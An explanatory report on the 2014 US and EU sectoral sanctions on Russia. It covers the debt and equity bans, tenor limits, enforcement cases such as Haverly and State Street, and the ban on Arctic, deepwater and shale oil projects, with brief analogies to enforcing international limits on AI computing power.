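# The 2014 Sectoral Sanctions on Russia and Graduated Enforcement of AI Limits

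## The 2014 crisis and the sanctions tools available before it

Economic sanctions are limits that a government places on dealings with a foreign country, company or person, usually to punish the target or change its conduct. In July 2014 the United States, soon joined by the European Union, imposed an unusual kind on Russia. It barred its investors and banks from supplying new long-term debt, and in some cases new shares, to a handful of large Russian banks and companies, most of them state-owned. It left their existing assets, payments and trade alone. The measures became known as sectoral sanctions because the legal authority for them applied by sector of the economy. They are also relevant to artificial intelligence. If governments ever agree to limit the computing power used for AI, some party may well exceed the limit slightly, and the others will need a proportionate response.

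### From Crimea to the Donbas

The crisis began in November 2013, when hundreds of thousands of people protested on the Maidan, Kyiv's central square, against President Viktor Yanukovych's turn toward Moscow. Yanukovych fled in late February 2014. On 27 February, soldiers without insignia seized control of Ukraine's Crimean peninsula. The European Court of Human Rights later dated Russia's effective control of Crimea from that day, as the Ukrainian rights group KHPG reports in *Victory for Ukraine as ECHR delivers damning judgement against Russia*. A hurried referendum followed on 16 March, and Russia signed what it called an accession treaty on 18 March, according to an account of the court's 2024 judgment on Crimea by ADC Memorial, a human rights organization.

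Armed pro-Russian groups then appeared in Donetsk and Luhansk, the two regions of eastern Ukraine that make up the Donbas. The same court dates the start of hostilities there to 11 May 2014, according to the Council of Europe's *The ECHR holds Russia accountable for widespread abuses of human rights* (2025). How far Moscow controlled these groups was disputed at the time. The court later found that Russia had effective control of the separatist areas from 11 May, through its own military presence and its military, political and economic support for the fighters (Global Rights Compliance, *ECtHR Issues its Judgment in the Inter-State Case*). That decision dates from January 2023 (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). In the spring of 2014, Western governments had to act on conduct that Russia denied and no court had yet ruled on.

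Harrell (2015) writes in *Lessons from Russia for the Future of Sanctions*, a brief for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that officials did not want to risk a direct military confrontation and saw no practical way to arm Ukraine well enough to win. Sanctions became the main means of coercion almost by default. By July Russia was sending large quantities of weapons to the separatists, and on 16 July the United States imposed the first sectoral sanctions. The next day separatists shot down a Malaysian airliner, flight MH17, with a Russian missile, killing almost 300 people. The EU imposed its own sectoral sanctions by the end of the month.

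### OFAC, blocking and the reach of the dollar

An American president usually imposes sanctions by executive order, a written instruction that has legal force when a statute authorizes it. In 2014 that statute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to restrict financial dealings after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The White House's *Executive Order 13660* (2014) declared the emergency on 6 March. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, is largely responsible for naming targets, writing rules and punishing violations. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) traces the office to December 1950, when President Truman froze Chinese and North Korean assets after China entered the Korean War.

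OFAC's standard tool is blocking. When OFAC blocks a person or company, anyone under US jurisdiction who holds that party's property must freeze it, and nearly all dealings with the party become illegal. According to OFAC's public guidance, the owner keeps title to the property but cannot use, move or sell it without permission. Blocked parties appear on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. If blocked parties own half or more of a company, that company is blocked too, even if OFAC has not named it. Listing a conglomerate can therefore also block hundreds of its subsidiaries.

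The rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized in the United States and their foreign branches, and anyone on American soil. They also affect a lot of business between foreign firms, because so much of it passes through American banks. A bank that needs to pay in dollars but has no American branch keeps a dollar account at a bank that does, called its correspondent. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of a Belarusian fertilizer producer that invoices a customer in Azerbaijan in dollars. Neither firm is American, but the money moves between accounts that their banks hold at large US banks. If the producer or its bank is on the SDN list, the American bank in the middle must stop the payment and freeze the funds.

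Few companies with international business can avoid the dollar. It was on one side of 89 percent of foreign exchange transactions in 2025, compared with 29 percent for the euro, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The U.S. Dollar’s Role as a Reserve Currency* (2026). These shares add up to 200 percent across all currencies because every trade involves two. Correa, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) report for the Federal Reserve that the dollar also leads in cross-border payments and in international bonds and loans. Its lead in bonds and loans matters more for the design of the 2014 sanctions.

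Foreign banks also feared punishment, and learned to obey OFAC's lists without much prompting. Edward Fishman, a former State Department official, said in ChinaTalk's *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare* that between 2010 and 2014 American authorities fined Standard Chartered about $1 billion, HSBC $2 billion and BNP Paribas $9 billion for sanctions violations, while New York's regulator threatened their licenses. This leverage has limits. Matvos and Neiman, in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, found that banks targeted by sanctions imposed from 2021 to 2025 lost correspondent accounts but often kept some access to the major currencies through longer, more fragile chains of intermediaries.

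### Debt, equity and the need to roll over

Besides its control over payments, the United States has leverage through the supply of money to borrow. Three terms help explain why this mattered in 2014. Debt is money that a company borrows and must repay, usually with interest, through either a bank loan or a bond, which is a promise of repayment that investors can buy and trade. Equity is ownership. A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but the buyers acquire part of the firm and a claim on its profits. The tenor of a debt is the time between its issue and its due date.

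Large companies rarely pay off maturing debt out of earnings. They roll it over, borrowing again to repay the old lenders. A company that owes $5 billion, with a fifth due each year, must find $1 billion every year even if it builds nothing new. If lenders refuse, it can use its earnings, cut its spending or ask its government for help, all of which hurt someone. Shorter maturities make the position worse because the company has to ask lenders for money more often.

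Russia's government owed fairly little and held large reserves, but its big companies were much more exposed. Harrell puts Russia's total foreign debt, corporate and sovereign, at more than $730 billion in July 2014, and cites an estimate that Russian companies would need about $120 billion of outside financing in 2015 just to roll over their existing debt.

### The freezes of March 2014 and the order held in reserve

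The first American measures were asset freezes on individuals, a method officials had already used on Iran and Syria. Executive Order 13660 of 6 March was aimed at separatists in Crimea. The White House's *Executive Order 13661* (2014), signed ten days later, extended the sanctions to Russian officials and those who supported them, and on 17 March the administration froze the assets of seven officials.

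On 20 March it blocked sixteen more, along with Bank Rossiya and four businessmen close to President Vladimir Putin (Gennady Timchenko, Yuri Kovalchuk and the brothers Arkady and Boris Rotenberg). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Officials, Members Of The Russian Leadership’s Inner Circle* (2014) described Bank Rossiya as the personal bank of senior Russian officials. The bank ranked seventeenth in Russia and had about $10 billion in assets. Institutional Investor's *Obama’s Warning Shot* contrasted it with Sberbank and VTB, the two state-controlled banks that dominated Russian finance, and reported that people in Russia and abroad had derided the early measures while billions in trade continued as normal.

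In a further round of sanctions on 28 April, Washington took care to avoid the large firms. It blocked Sergei Chemezov, the head of the state arms and technology group Rostec, but VOA reported the Treasury's statement that Rostec itself was not under sanctions. Washington also blocked Igor Sechin, who ran the state oil company Rosneft, but not the company, which continued to borrow.

Even these narrow freezes had side effects. *Not-So-Smart Sanctions* (2016) recounts that Visa and MasterCard suspended services connected with the targeted banks in March 2014, and that many Western banks, afraid of legal trouble, cut off ordinary customers along with the billionaire owners. Bank Rossiya was small, and anyone considering a freeze on Sberbank had to expect much larger side effects.

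On the same day as the Bank Rossiya freeze, President Obama signed a third, much broader order, Executive Order 13662. The order (Federal Register, 2014) allows the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the Secretary of State, to choose sectors of the Russian economy, "such as financial services, energy, metals and mining, engineering," and defense, and then to block any person who operates in them. The government does not have to show that the person did anything in Ukraine.

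The order allowed a full asset freeze, but under section 1(b) its prohibitions apply except where regulations, directives or licenses provide otherwise. That exception mattered because it let OFAC apply only part of the order to a given company. OFAC did this in July with the ban on new debt and equity, which it set out in numbered directives.

The order did not block anyone when it was signed. *U.S. Threatens to Cut Off Whole Sectors of the Russian Economy* (The Moscow Times, 2014) reported that Obama presented it as preparation for "more severe actions" if Russia escalated, and warned that such sanctions could also disrupt the global economy. Harrell reads the delay as deliberate, with officials using the threat to deter an intervention in eastern Ukraine and using the time to design workable sanctions. Fishman told ChinaTalk that the political will was lacking and that officials did not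 know which sanctions their own economies could tolerate. Both accounts can be true, but together they suggest that officials made the threat before they had worked out what it would contain, which gave Moscow some reason to doubt it.

### Why officials would not block the largest firms

Russia's economy was larger than any OFAC had dealt with. It produced about $2.1 trillion a year before the sanctions, which Harrell describes as twice the combined output of every other country under significant US sanctions. His country figures, led by Iran at $369 billion, add up to only about $742 billion, so the ratio was closer to three. Size alone does not rule out blocking, but it means that the frozen contracts involve many more outsiders.

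Most of those outsiders were European. Trade between the EU and Russia was about €369 billion a year, and EU investment in Russia was nearly €190 billion, while American goods trade with Russia was about $40 billion. Europe therefore had more leverage than the United States and more to lose from using it. Russia also exported 7.2 million barrels of oil a day and supplied roughly a third of Europe's natural gas. If OFAC had blocked Gazprom, the state gas company, any dollar payment for gas that passed through an American bank would have been at risk, and Russia might have responded by closing the pipelines. According to Fishman, the Treasury feared that a gas cutoff would set off a financial crisis in Europe that would spread to the United States.

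The size of Russia's banks was a separate worry. At the end of 2013 Sberbank held more assets than American banks such as Bank of New York Mellon and PNC. Daleep Singh, who helped design the sanctions at the Treasury, compared Russia's largest banks in size and complexity to Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank whose failure in 2008 turned a credit slump into a global panic. He made the comparison in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Assessing the Use of Sanctions in Addressing National Security and Foreign Policy* (Singh, 2019), and added that causing a financial crisis in Russia "was never our objective."

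Executive Order 13662 forbids Americans to provide funds to a blocked party or receive funds from one. If Sberbank had been blocked, an American lender could not have collected its money without a license, even if Sberbank was willing and able to pay. A full block would have immediately turned good loans into bad ones for Western banks that had only recently come through the eurozone crisis of 2011 and 2012.

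Europe also had a legal difficulty. In *Kadi v. Council* (2008), the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that people under EU sanctions have due process rights to contest an asset freeze. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had sued after the EU froze his assets because he was on a United Nations terrorism list. Dozens of other people and companies then sued successfully. To defend a freeze based on a target's alleged acts, the EU now needed clear evidence it could show in court, but much of what governments know about such acts is classified. Later rulings suggested that judges might also ask whether a sanction was proportionate to the offense.

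Harrell concludes that this litigation pushed the EU toward bans on whole sectors and measures based on what a company is, for instance state-owned. He notes the irony that governments had developed targeted sanctions because the broad ones on Iraq in the 1990s did so much harm to civilians. However, *Kadi* is a weaker reason than the economic ones for not blocking Russia's largest companies, since a state bank is easy to identify as one. The case law discouraged the March approach of gradually listing individuals and firms by name, which required a separate file of evidence for each.

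Some experts disagreed with this caution. Fiona Hill, a former US intelligence officer for Russia then at the Brookings Institution, said in March 2014 that only all-encompassing sanctions like those on Iran would have any real impact. Looking back, Fishman also thinks Obama should have imposed much tougher sanctions on Russia, though he grants that officials faced a new problem with no established plan to follow. Hill was considering what it would take to influence Putin, while the officials were worried about what Europe could bear. Both could be right, in which case no measure was both strong enough to work and safe enough to use.

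Talley reported in *In next Russia sanctions, West plans to use scalpel, not hammer* (2014) that Western planners meant to target a limited number of companies and people in energy, finance and arms rather than whole industries. Blanc and Weiss of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, later summarized the planners' aims as imposing significant costs on the Kremlin, deterring further aggression and supporting diplomacy. Those aims required a measure that would hurt Russia and still leave room to go further or stop, and the planners bet that one existed.

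Russia's violation was grave but limited. It had taken Crimea and was supporting a war in Donetsk and Luhansk, but it had not marched on Kyiv. A state that ran more AI chips than an agreement allowed, while keeping to the other terms, would pose a similar problem. The other parties might find their heaviest penalty too damaging to use and a protest too weak to matter. Is a partial, stepwise and reversible measure a good response to a partial violation?

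## What the debt and equity ban prohibited and what it allowed

In July 2014, OFAC's *Directive 1 Pursuant to EO 13662* barred Americans from buying, selling, financing or otherwise dealing in new shares of the banks on an attached list, or new debt of those banks that ran for more than 90 days. It expressly permitted all other transactions with the banks, as long as they did not involve a blocked party's property. The measure was a partial restriction because it banned only specified dealings, whereas blocking would have made nearly every dealing with the banks illegal without a license from OFAC.

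The default also determines how a bank handles a payment. The bank must freeze any money in which a blocked party has an interest. It processes a payment involving a company on the SSI list as usual, unless the payment serves a forbidden loan or share sale. In that case the bank should refuse the payment and report the refusal within ten business days, according to *Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions*, OFAC's collected answers to public questions. The listed company keeps control of its property in either case.

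OFAC used both tools on 16 July, when it blocked eight Russian arms makers, including the rifle manufacturer Kalashnikov, and put Rosneft on the SSI list. American dealers could keep or resell Kalashnikov rifles they had already paid for in full, but they could not order more. A dealer who held rifles on consignment had to ask OFAC what to do with them, because Kalashnikov still had an interest in them. By contrast, an American firm that sold software to Rosneft could keep selling it as long as Rosneft paid within 90 days.

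### Three directives and their tenors

The first four companies on the SSI list were Gazprombank, the state development bank Vnesheconombank (VEB), Rosneft and the gas producer Novatek. OFAC put the two banks under Directive 1, for the financial sector, and the other two under Directive 2, for energy. On 29 July it added VTB, Bank of Moscow and Russian Agricultural Bank to Directive 1. It did not add Sberbank until 12 September, when it also added the oil producer Gazprom Neft and the pipeline operator Transneft to Directive 2 and created Directive 3 for the defense sector, with Rostec as its only member. OFAC's *Sanctions Actions Pursuant to Executive Orders 13660, 13661 and 13662* (2014) gives the full texts and dates. It lists Gazprom itself only under Directive 4, which dealt with future oil projects, and not under any of the three debt directives.

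OFAC shortened the permitted tenors in September 2014 and again in November 2017 under a new statute. Its guidance lists the following limits.

| Directive | Date on which the debt arose | Forbidden if longer than | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (banks) | 16 July to 11 September 2014 | 90 days | Forbidden |
| 1 (banks) | 12 September 2014 to 27 November 2017 | 30 days | Forbidden |
| 1 (banks) | From 28 November 2017 | 14 days | Forbidden |
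| 2 (energy) | 16 July 2014 to 27 November 2017 | 90 days | Allowed |
| 2 (energy) | From 28 November 2017 | 60 days | Allowed |
| 3 (defense) | From 12 September 2014 | 30 days | Allowed |

The limit depends on when the debt arose. A 60-day loan made to VTB in August 2014 stayed lawful after the limit fell to 30 days, as long as nobody changed its terms. The restrictions also apply to each company only from the date it was listed, so the 90-day limit never applied to Sberbank.

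None of the directives gives a reason for barring new shares only in banks. One plausible reason is that regulators let a bank lend only in proportion to the shareholders' money it has available to absorb losses. A Russian bank that could sell shares in New York could therefore have strengthened itself even without the bond market. An oil company has less need of new shareholders because it earns dollars from its exports. This is a guess, however, and the EU also barred new shares in state oil companies.

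The list of what remained legal was long:

- Americans could hold debt and shares issued before the listing, collect what the company owed on them, and buy more of them from other investors.
- They could lend to a listed company for any period up to the permitted tenor. Banks borrow overnight to settle their payments, so a ban on short loans could have disrupted payments as well.
- American banks could keep correspondent accounts for the listed banks and clear their dollar payments, unless the payment served a forbidden transaction.
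- They could trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of something else. Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Sectoral Sanctions on Russian Energy and Finance Sectors* (2014), a law firm's alert from the following day, notes that OFAC licensed even derivatives linked to forbidden new debt. The trader could not buy, hold or sell the debt itself.
- A listed bank could still underwrite another company's shares or trade another company's bonds with Americans, because the ban covered only securities that listed companies issued.
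- Ordinary trade in goods and services could continue if the listed company paid on time.

The directives applied to Americans everywhere and to transactions within the United States. A bank in Singapore could therefore make Sberbank a ten-year loan in Singapore dollars without breaking American rules. A loan in US dollars would normally pass through a bank in New York, which would have to refuse it. Under a later American law, foreign banks can lose their US accounts for handling large transactions for blocked Russians, but OFAC has said they do not face this penalty solely for serving companies on the SSI list.

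### A $1 billion bond before and after listing

Suppose a Russian state bank has a $1 billion bond due on 1 September 2014, and OFAC lists the bank under Directive 1 on 29 July, the day it listed VTB. On 28 July, an American bank can still deal with the Russian bank much as it would with a German one. It can arrange a new five-year, $1 billion bond, buy part of it and sell the rest to American pension funds, or it can lend the whole sum itself. It can also buy newly issued shares in the Russian bank.

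On 29 July all of that becomes illegal. The American bank can still keep the old bond, sell it to another investor, or collect the principal and interest on 1 September, and it can clear the dollars the Russian bank uses to pay. It can also lend the Russian bank $1 billion for 90 days from 1 September, which takes the loan to 30 November. By then the limit has dropped to 30 days, so the next loan comes due on 30 December and the one after that in January. To cover the five years of the bond it had hoped to issue, the Russian bank would need about 60 loans in a row at the 30-day limit, or about 130 at the later 14-day limit. Because the lender must be free to refuse each time, a bank that makes ten-year loans to factories cannot safely fund them this way.

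The American bank could still pay out a loan after the listing if the two banks had signed a credit agreement on 28 July that fixed the amount, the interest rate and a five-year repayment period, but not if they signed the same agreement on 29 July.

Under Directive 1, the American holder of the old bond gets paid without a license, which a full block would require. The Russian bank has to find $1 billion from its own earnings, its government or lenders outside the ban. The measure has little effect on the first day and more as each old debt matures. The exemption for old debt protects Western creditors and gives the target some time to adjust.

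### Letters of credit, old facilities and other hard cases

OFAC's broad definition of debt covers bonds, loans, guarantees, letters of credit, commercial paper, and a supplier's agreement to deferred payment, with or without interest. Most of the hard cases depend on whether a listed company gets credit for longer than the permitted tenor on terms agreed after its listing.

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller once the seller presents the right documents, usually proof of shipment. If Rosneft is the seller, it receives money and owes nothing, so OFAC allows Americans to take part however long the letter lasts. If Rosneft is the buyer, the letter extends credit to Rosneft, and Americans may not deal in a new one that lasts longer than the permitted term. If a listed bank issues the letter, an American bank that pays the seller must get its money back from the listed bank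 within the limit, which has been 14 days since November 2017.

A listed company can also keep drawing long-term money from an American lender under an old credit line, as long as the contract fixed the repayment period, the interest rate and the maximum amount before the listing. If the parties negotiate new terms for a drawdown, the tenor limit applies to that drawdown. A lender may leave an old credit line, and another lender may take its place.

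A lender can get around a 30-day limit by making 30-day loans repeatedly. OFAC permits this if the borrower repays each loan in full before taking the next and the contract leaves the lender free to refuse. An American bank could therefore have kept lending to Sberbank for years, but Sberbank could never count on having the money next month, and that uncertainty was most of the burden the ban imposed. The September 2014 versions of the directives also forbid any transaction intended to evade them, so a secret promise to renew the loan would be a violation.

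The ownership rule for blocked companies applies here too, so the limits cover unlisted firms in which listed companies together own half or more. A firm is covered if two listed banks own 25 percent each, but not if its only listed owner is a bank with 49 percent. A lender therefore has to research who owns its customer and any unlisted borrower that might pass the money on. An American bank may lend for five years to a trading company that buys from Rosneft, but not if Rosneft is the real borrower.

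Shares caused a different problem, because old and new ones look alike. Americans could trade Sberbank shares issued before 12 September 2014 but not later ones, and OFAC left it to buyers to tell them apart. The law firm Dechert pointed out that the international codes that identify securities don't include an issue date. It warned that if a sanctioned bank sold new shares, investors might avoid the old ones too, and the companies that compile stock indexes might drop the bank altogether. Some fund managers might sell everything, probably at a discount, to avoid the work of checking, even though the vast majority of the sanctioned companies' securities were old and legal to trade. Dechert was making a forecast, but partial bans have this weakness in general, because firms that find it too expensive to work out exactly what is banned may also avoid much of what is allowed.

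### How the European ban differed

The EU adopted its own version, Regulation 833/2014, on 31 July 2014. It was similar in design but had different gaps. Harrell notes that the EU ban covered Sberbank from the start, while the US ban did not, and that the EU at first restricted securities but not bank loans, which mattered to several continental banks. Both sides closed these gaps on 12 September.

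From that date the EU applied a 30-day limit to oil companies as well as banks, while OFAC allowed energy firms 90 days. The EU also chose its energy targets by published criteria: state control or majority state ownership, assets of more than 1 trillion roubles, and at least half of revenue from selling or transporting oil. Litigation after *Kadi* had pushed the EU toward criteria of this kind. Rosneft, Transneft and Gazprom Neft met them. Novatek was on the American list but not the European one.

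The US and EU lists had no defense company in common. Dechert lists the EU's targets as Oboronprom, United Aircraft Corporation and the tank maker Uralvagonzavod. OFAC had already blocked Uralvagonzavod outright in July, so an American bank had to freeze its payments, while a European bank could still clear them.

The EU and US bans differed most in their exceptions. The EU regulation, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *PJSC Rosneft Oil Company v Her Majesty's Treasury and Others* (2017), let European banks make long-term loans to listed companies if the loans had a "specific and documented objective" of financing lawful trade between the EU and another country. A European bank could give Sberbank two years to pay for German machinery, while an American bank could give it only 30 days to pay for American machinery. The EU also allowed emergency loans to keep the listed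 banks' European subsidiaries solvent. Its ban covered a listed company's subsidiaries only if they were outside the EU and the company owned more than half of them. OFAC's rule covered subsidiaries anywhere if the company owned at least half.

Each exception protected someone in Europe, either exporters or depositors at a Russian-owned bank. The EU had more trade to protect than the United States, so it is not surprising that its ban was in some ways less complete. But a company that operated in both places had to follow two sets of rules for the same borrower.

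### The Rosneft judgment

Rosneft sued the British government in London in November 2014. The High Court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which had decided *Kadi*. Rosneft argued that the sanctions were disproportionate, that they unfairly singled out parts of the oil sector, and that their wording was too vague to support criminal penalties.

The court upheld the sanctions in March 2017. On proportionality, it gave the EU governments wide discretion and said it would strike down a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The stated aim was to raise the cost to Russia of its actions in Ukraine, so it made sense to target Rosneft, a major oil company 69.5 percent owned by a state holding company. The court accepted that sanctions by their nature also harm people who are not responsible for the conduct that led to them. It also took into account that the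 measures had gradually become more severe. It did not object to singling out companies that relied on European technology, since the sanctions would work best where Russia could not find a substitute elsewhere.

On vagueness, the court observed that the regulation defined some of the disputed terms and gave examples of others. Member states could punish violations without waiting for a ruling on the terms' exact meaning.

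Yet one passage had been unclear even to the governments themselves. It required authorization for "financial assistance" connected with sales of certain oil equipment. The blog EU Law Radar recounts testimony from a British civil servant that some member states, unlike Britain, did not think the phrase covered a bank that merely processed a payment. For more than two and a half years, the same transfer might have needed a permit in London but not in another EU capital, until the court decided that processing a payment was not financial assistance.

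The court took the stricter view on securities. Russian companies often reach foreign investors through global depositary receipts, certificates that a bank issues abroad to represent shares it holds on deposit. Rosneft wanted to know whether the ban covered new receipts for old shares. The court ruled that it did, according to One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers that represented Britain's financial regulator in the case. OFAC's guidance, by contrast, lets Americans issue new receipts on a listed bank's old shares and on any shares of an energy company such as Rosneft. Both answers are reasonable. A new receipt on an old share raises no money for the company, which supports OFAC's reading, but it is also a newly issued security, which the EU text prohibited.

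### Screening software and late invoices

Sanctions software compares the names in a payment with the names on a list. This is often enough for the SDN list, since a true match usually means that the bank must stop the payment. After a match with the SSI list, someone still has to find out which directive applies, when the debt arose, how long it runs and whether the parties have amended the contract. Harrell reports that US officials did not fully anticipate how much trouble automated software would have with the new list, and that banks had to build new systems, often labor-intensive ones, to comply. American and European firms paid for this work, but the amount is unknown because the evidence is anecdotal and Harrell gives no total.

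Companies outside finance had a harder time recognizing that the rules applied to them. OFAC counts an unpaid invoice as debt. For goods, the allowed tenor starts when ownership passes to the listed company, and for services it starts on the date of the final invoice. If the listed company pays after the tenor ends, the supplier may not accept the money without permission.

Haverly Systems, a small software company in New Jersey, settled with OFAC for accepting late payments from Rosneft. In August 2015 it sent Rosneft two invoices, payable in 30 to 70 days. The invoices themselves were lawful because these terms fell within the 90-day limit, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *New Jersey Software Company Settles with OFAC for Accepting Late Payments*. Rosneft then asked for corrected tax documents, which took Haverly several months to obtain. Rosneft paid the first invoice about nine months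 after its date. Banks rejected four attempts to pay the second. At Rosneft's suggestion, Haverly reissued that invoice with a new date, and it received the money in January 2017.

OFAC's *Enforcement Information for April 25, 2019* (2019) announced a $75,375 settlement with Haverly, against a legal maximum of $590,282. Aiyar, Stellmach and colleagues (2019), writing for the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, called it the first penalty under the Russian sectoral sanctions. OFAC accepted that the payments did minimal harm to the sanctions program and that it would probably have licensed them if Haverly had asked.

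This is an odd result for a rule meant to stop Americans from lending to Rosneft, because Haverly broke it by accepting payment of a debt. If Haverly had refused the money and never sought a license, Rosneft would have kept both the software and the cash. The rule is strict because, if suppliers could always accept late payment, a listed company could turn every bill into a long, interest-free loan by paying late. The license procedure is supposed to separate honest delays from disguised credit, but it only works for firms that know they need a license, and Haverly had no sanctions compliance program.

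A larger case followed in 2024. Charles River, a Massachusetts company that State Street bank bought in October 2018, sold subsidiaries of Sberbank and VTB access to a trading communications network. By 2016 an American bank had rejected two of their payments as too late. At least one customer then asked for old invoices to be redated, and Charles River staff began doing this regularly, redating one invoice six times. A collections manager promised to "do whatever it takes to get this invoice paid," according to OFAC's enforcement release (2024). At least 18 employees took part in the redating or knew about it.

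State Street's checks after the purchase identified some of these customers as subject to Directive 1, but did not cover late invoices. The screening system raised alerts about the payments, but the staff who reviewed them did not know what the partial ban prohibited and dismissed them by hand. The redating and late payments continued for another 19 months. OFAC counted 38 apparent violations on invoices worth about $1.27 million, and State Street paid $7,452,501, nearly six times that amount.

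The old-contract exemption did not help Charles River either. According to the settlement agreement, which OFAC also published, the company and its Russian customers had amended their master contracts several times, and each amendment brought the contract under the version of Directive 1 then in force. A routine change to an old agreement could therefore shorten the time a customer had to pay.

State Street responded by refusing all new customers subject to Directive 1, including their majority-owned subsidiaries, and by February 2022 it had ended its relationships with every SSI customer that came with Charles River. It also enlarged its sanctions review team by a quarter. Selling these customers network access had always been legal if they paid on time, but State Street decided that a few small accounts were not worth the risk. The ban on long-term credit became, in effect, a ban on doing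 business with them. State Street is only one bank, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave it other reasons to leave. Still, OFAC can define exactly what a partial restriction permits, but it has no way to make companies do the business it permits.

### ExxonMobil and fair notice

The best-known court case about a blocked person acting for a company that was not blocked concerns contracts signed before the directives existed. OFAC blocked Igor Sechin in April 2014 but did not block Rosneft, and ExxonMobil went on working with the company. On 23 May Sechin signed eight contracts with Exxon on Rosneft's behalf. OFAC considered his signature a service from a blocked person and fined Exxon $2 million in 2017. Exxon sued the same day.

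In *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (2019), Judge Jane Boyle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas threw out the fine because Exxon had lacked fair notice that its conduct was illegal. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, an agency may punish a company only if the company, acting in good faith, could have worked out from the rules and public statements what the agency required. Boyle agreed that signing a contract could be a service. But the regulations did not explain when an American company "receives" a service, and although Exxon had benefited from Sechin's signature, he had signed for Rosneft.

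Official statements supported both sides. The White House had described its targets as the personal assets of Russian officials, not the companies they managed. The Treasury had announced that Rosneft was not under sanctions, but the same announcement generally prohibited transactions involving Sechin. OFAC's best evidence was an answer it published in 2013, warning Americans not to sign contracts with a blocked Burmese minister even if they could still do business with the ministry. Boyle rejected this evidence because, under OFAC's own regulations, similar language might mean different things in different sanctions programs. OFAC did not publish a clear answer for Russia until August 2014, almost three months after the contracts.

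Exxon had never asked OFAC for advice. Boyle called its decision to go ahead risky, "and perhaps imprudent," and counted the failure to ask against it, but held that the government was still responsible for making the rule clear. The uncertainty arose because the sanctions blocked Sechin, who ran Rosneft, but not Rosneft itself. Boyle also noted that if he had owned half of the company, the block would have extended to it and the contracts would plainly have been illegal.

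The decision does not bind courts outside that district, and *Court Vacates $2 Million OFAC Penalty*, a commentary on JD Supra, described the facts as unique but expected the decision to influence how agencies deal with companies. The decision also does not count against the three debt directives, which were much clearer. When OFAC issued the first two, it published answers the same day about what they still allowed. Its rule on late payment followed in December 2014, eight months before Haverly sent its invoices, so Haverly could have read it even though it had not asked for advice either.

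## Restricting future oil projects while leaving current production alone

On 12 September 2014 OFAC issued Directive 4, which barred Americans from helping Russia's largest oil companies develop certain new kinds of oil field. This created a second problem for ExxonMobil's contracts with Rosneft, unrelated to who had signed them. Earlier directives had limited the companies' access to debt, and this one limited their access to equipment and expertise, mostly for projects that were years away from producing oil. Russia could keep pumping and selling oil from nearly all its existing fields, much as a country cut off from new AI chips could keep running the ones it had.

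### What Directive 4 and the export controls covered

OFAC's *Directive 4 under Executive Order 13662* (2014) forbids Americans to supply goods, services or technology for exploration or production at deepwater, Arctic offshore or shale projects that could produce oil in Russia. The ban applies only to projects involving one of five companies OFAC listed: Gazprom, Gazprom Neft, Lukoil, Rosneft and Surgutneftegaz.

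OFAC's guidance defines deepwater as more than 500 feet. An Arctic offshore project is one that drills from the sea north of the Arctic Circle, so a well that starts on land and runs sideways under the Arctic seabed is exempt. Shale projects include those in other fine-grained rock, such as some limestones and sandstones. The directive covers projects that might produce both oil and gas, but not those that can produce only gas. Americans may transport or refine the oil once it has left the field's storage tanks. Banks and insurers may serve the projects, although the separate limits on lending to Rosneft and Gazprom Neft still apply.

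Because the rule sorts projects by type, not age, it did catch some current production. Gazprom had been pumping oil from the Prirazlomnoye field in the Arctic since December 2013, according to OE Digital's *Frosty Relations*. But this was an exception, as Russia's production at the time came mainly from conventional oil on land, according to CNAS (2024), the think tank that published Harrell's brief.

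The US Commerce Department had already restricted equipment for the same kinds of project, in controls it announced on 29 July and put into force on 6 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russian Oil Industry Sanctions and Addition of Person to the Entity List* (2014) required a license for items such as drilling rigs, Arctic-capable marine equipment, high-pressure pumps and software for hydraulic fracturing. An exporter needed a license if it knew that an item would go to such a project or could not find out whether it would. Officials would by default refuse licenses for projects that might produce oil. The rule made no exception for goods already on their way to an American port.

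These controls left a gap because, as Harrell explains, Western companies could keep working on the projects with equipment already in Russia or bought in third countries. The September ban on services closed the gap for American companies, but less completely for European ones. The EU banned drilling, well testing and the supply of specialized vessels, but Crowell & Moring's *Enforcing the Peace* (2014) notes that the ban exempted existing contracts. The United States gave its companies 14 days to wind down. Since Western oil companies had signed their main Russian partnerships years earlier, an exemption for existing contracts could have spared much of the work the ban was meant to stop.

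In the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017, Congress extended Directive 4 to projects outside Russia. OFAC's *Directive 4 (as Amended on October 31, 2017) under Executive Order 13662* (2017) covers deepwater, Arctic offshore and shale oil projects anywhere in the world if they began on or after 29 January 2018 and listed companies hold at least 33 percent of the ownership or a majority of the votes. A project begins when a government grants the rights to explore or produce. If Rosneft took a third of a new deepwater oil field off Brazil, an American drilling contractor could not work there. The ban would also apply if two listed companies each held 20 percent. This made it harder for a Russian company to learn deepwater drilling from American partners elsewhere and use those skills in Russia.

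### Why officials spared existing fields and gas

Oil averaged $104 a barrel when the first sanctions began, according to *Impact of Sanctions on Russia's Energy Sector* (Coote, 2018). A sudden loss of Russian supply would have raised the price further and risked a global downturn. It might not have cost Russia much, because if a 10 percent loss of oil exports had raised the price by more than 11 percent, Russia's oil export revenue would have risen. Atlantic Council's *Energy Sanctions and Russia* (2015) puts Russia's 2014 export earnings at about $270 billion from oil and oil products and $60 billion from gas. Europe had fewer ways to replace Russian gas than Russian oil.

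Russia's older oil fields were in decline. Harrell reports that officials expected the country to need Arctic and shale oil to maintain production over time, and it was relying on Western technology and partners to develop them. Robert McNally, an energy adviser to President George W. Bush, told The Moscow Times (2014) that such restrictions would target "the major source of Russia's potential future energy production growth."

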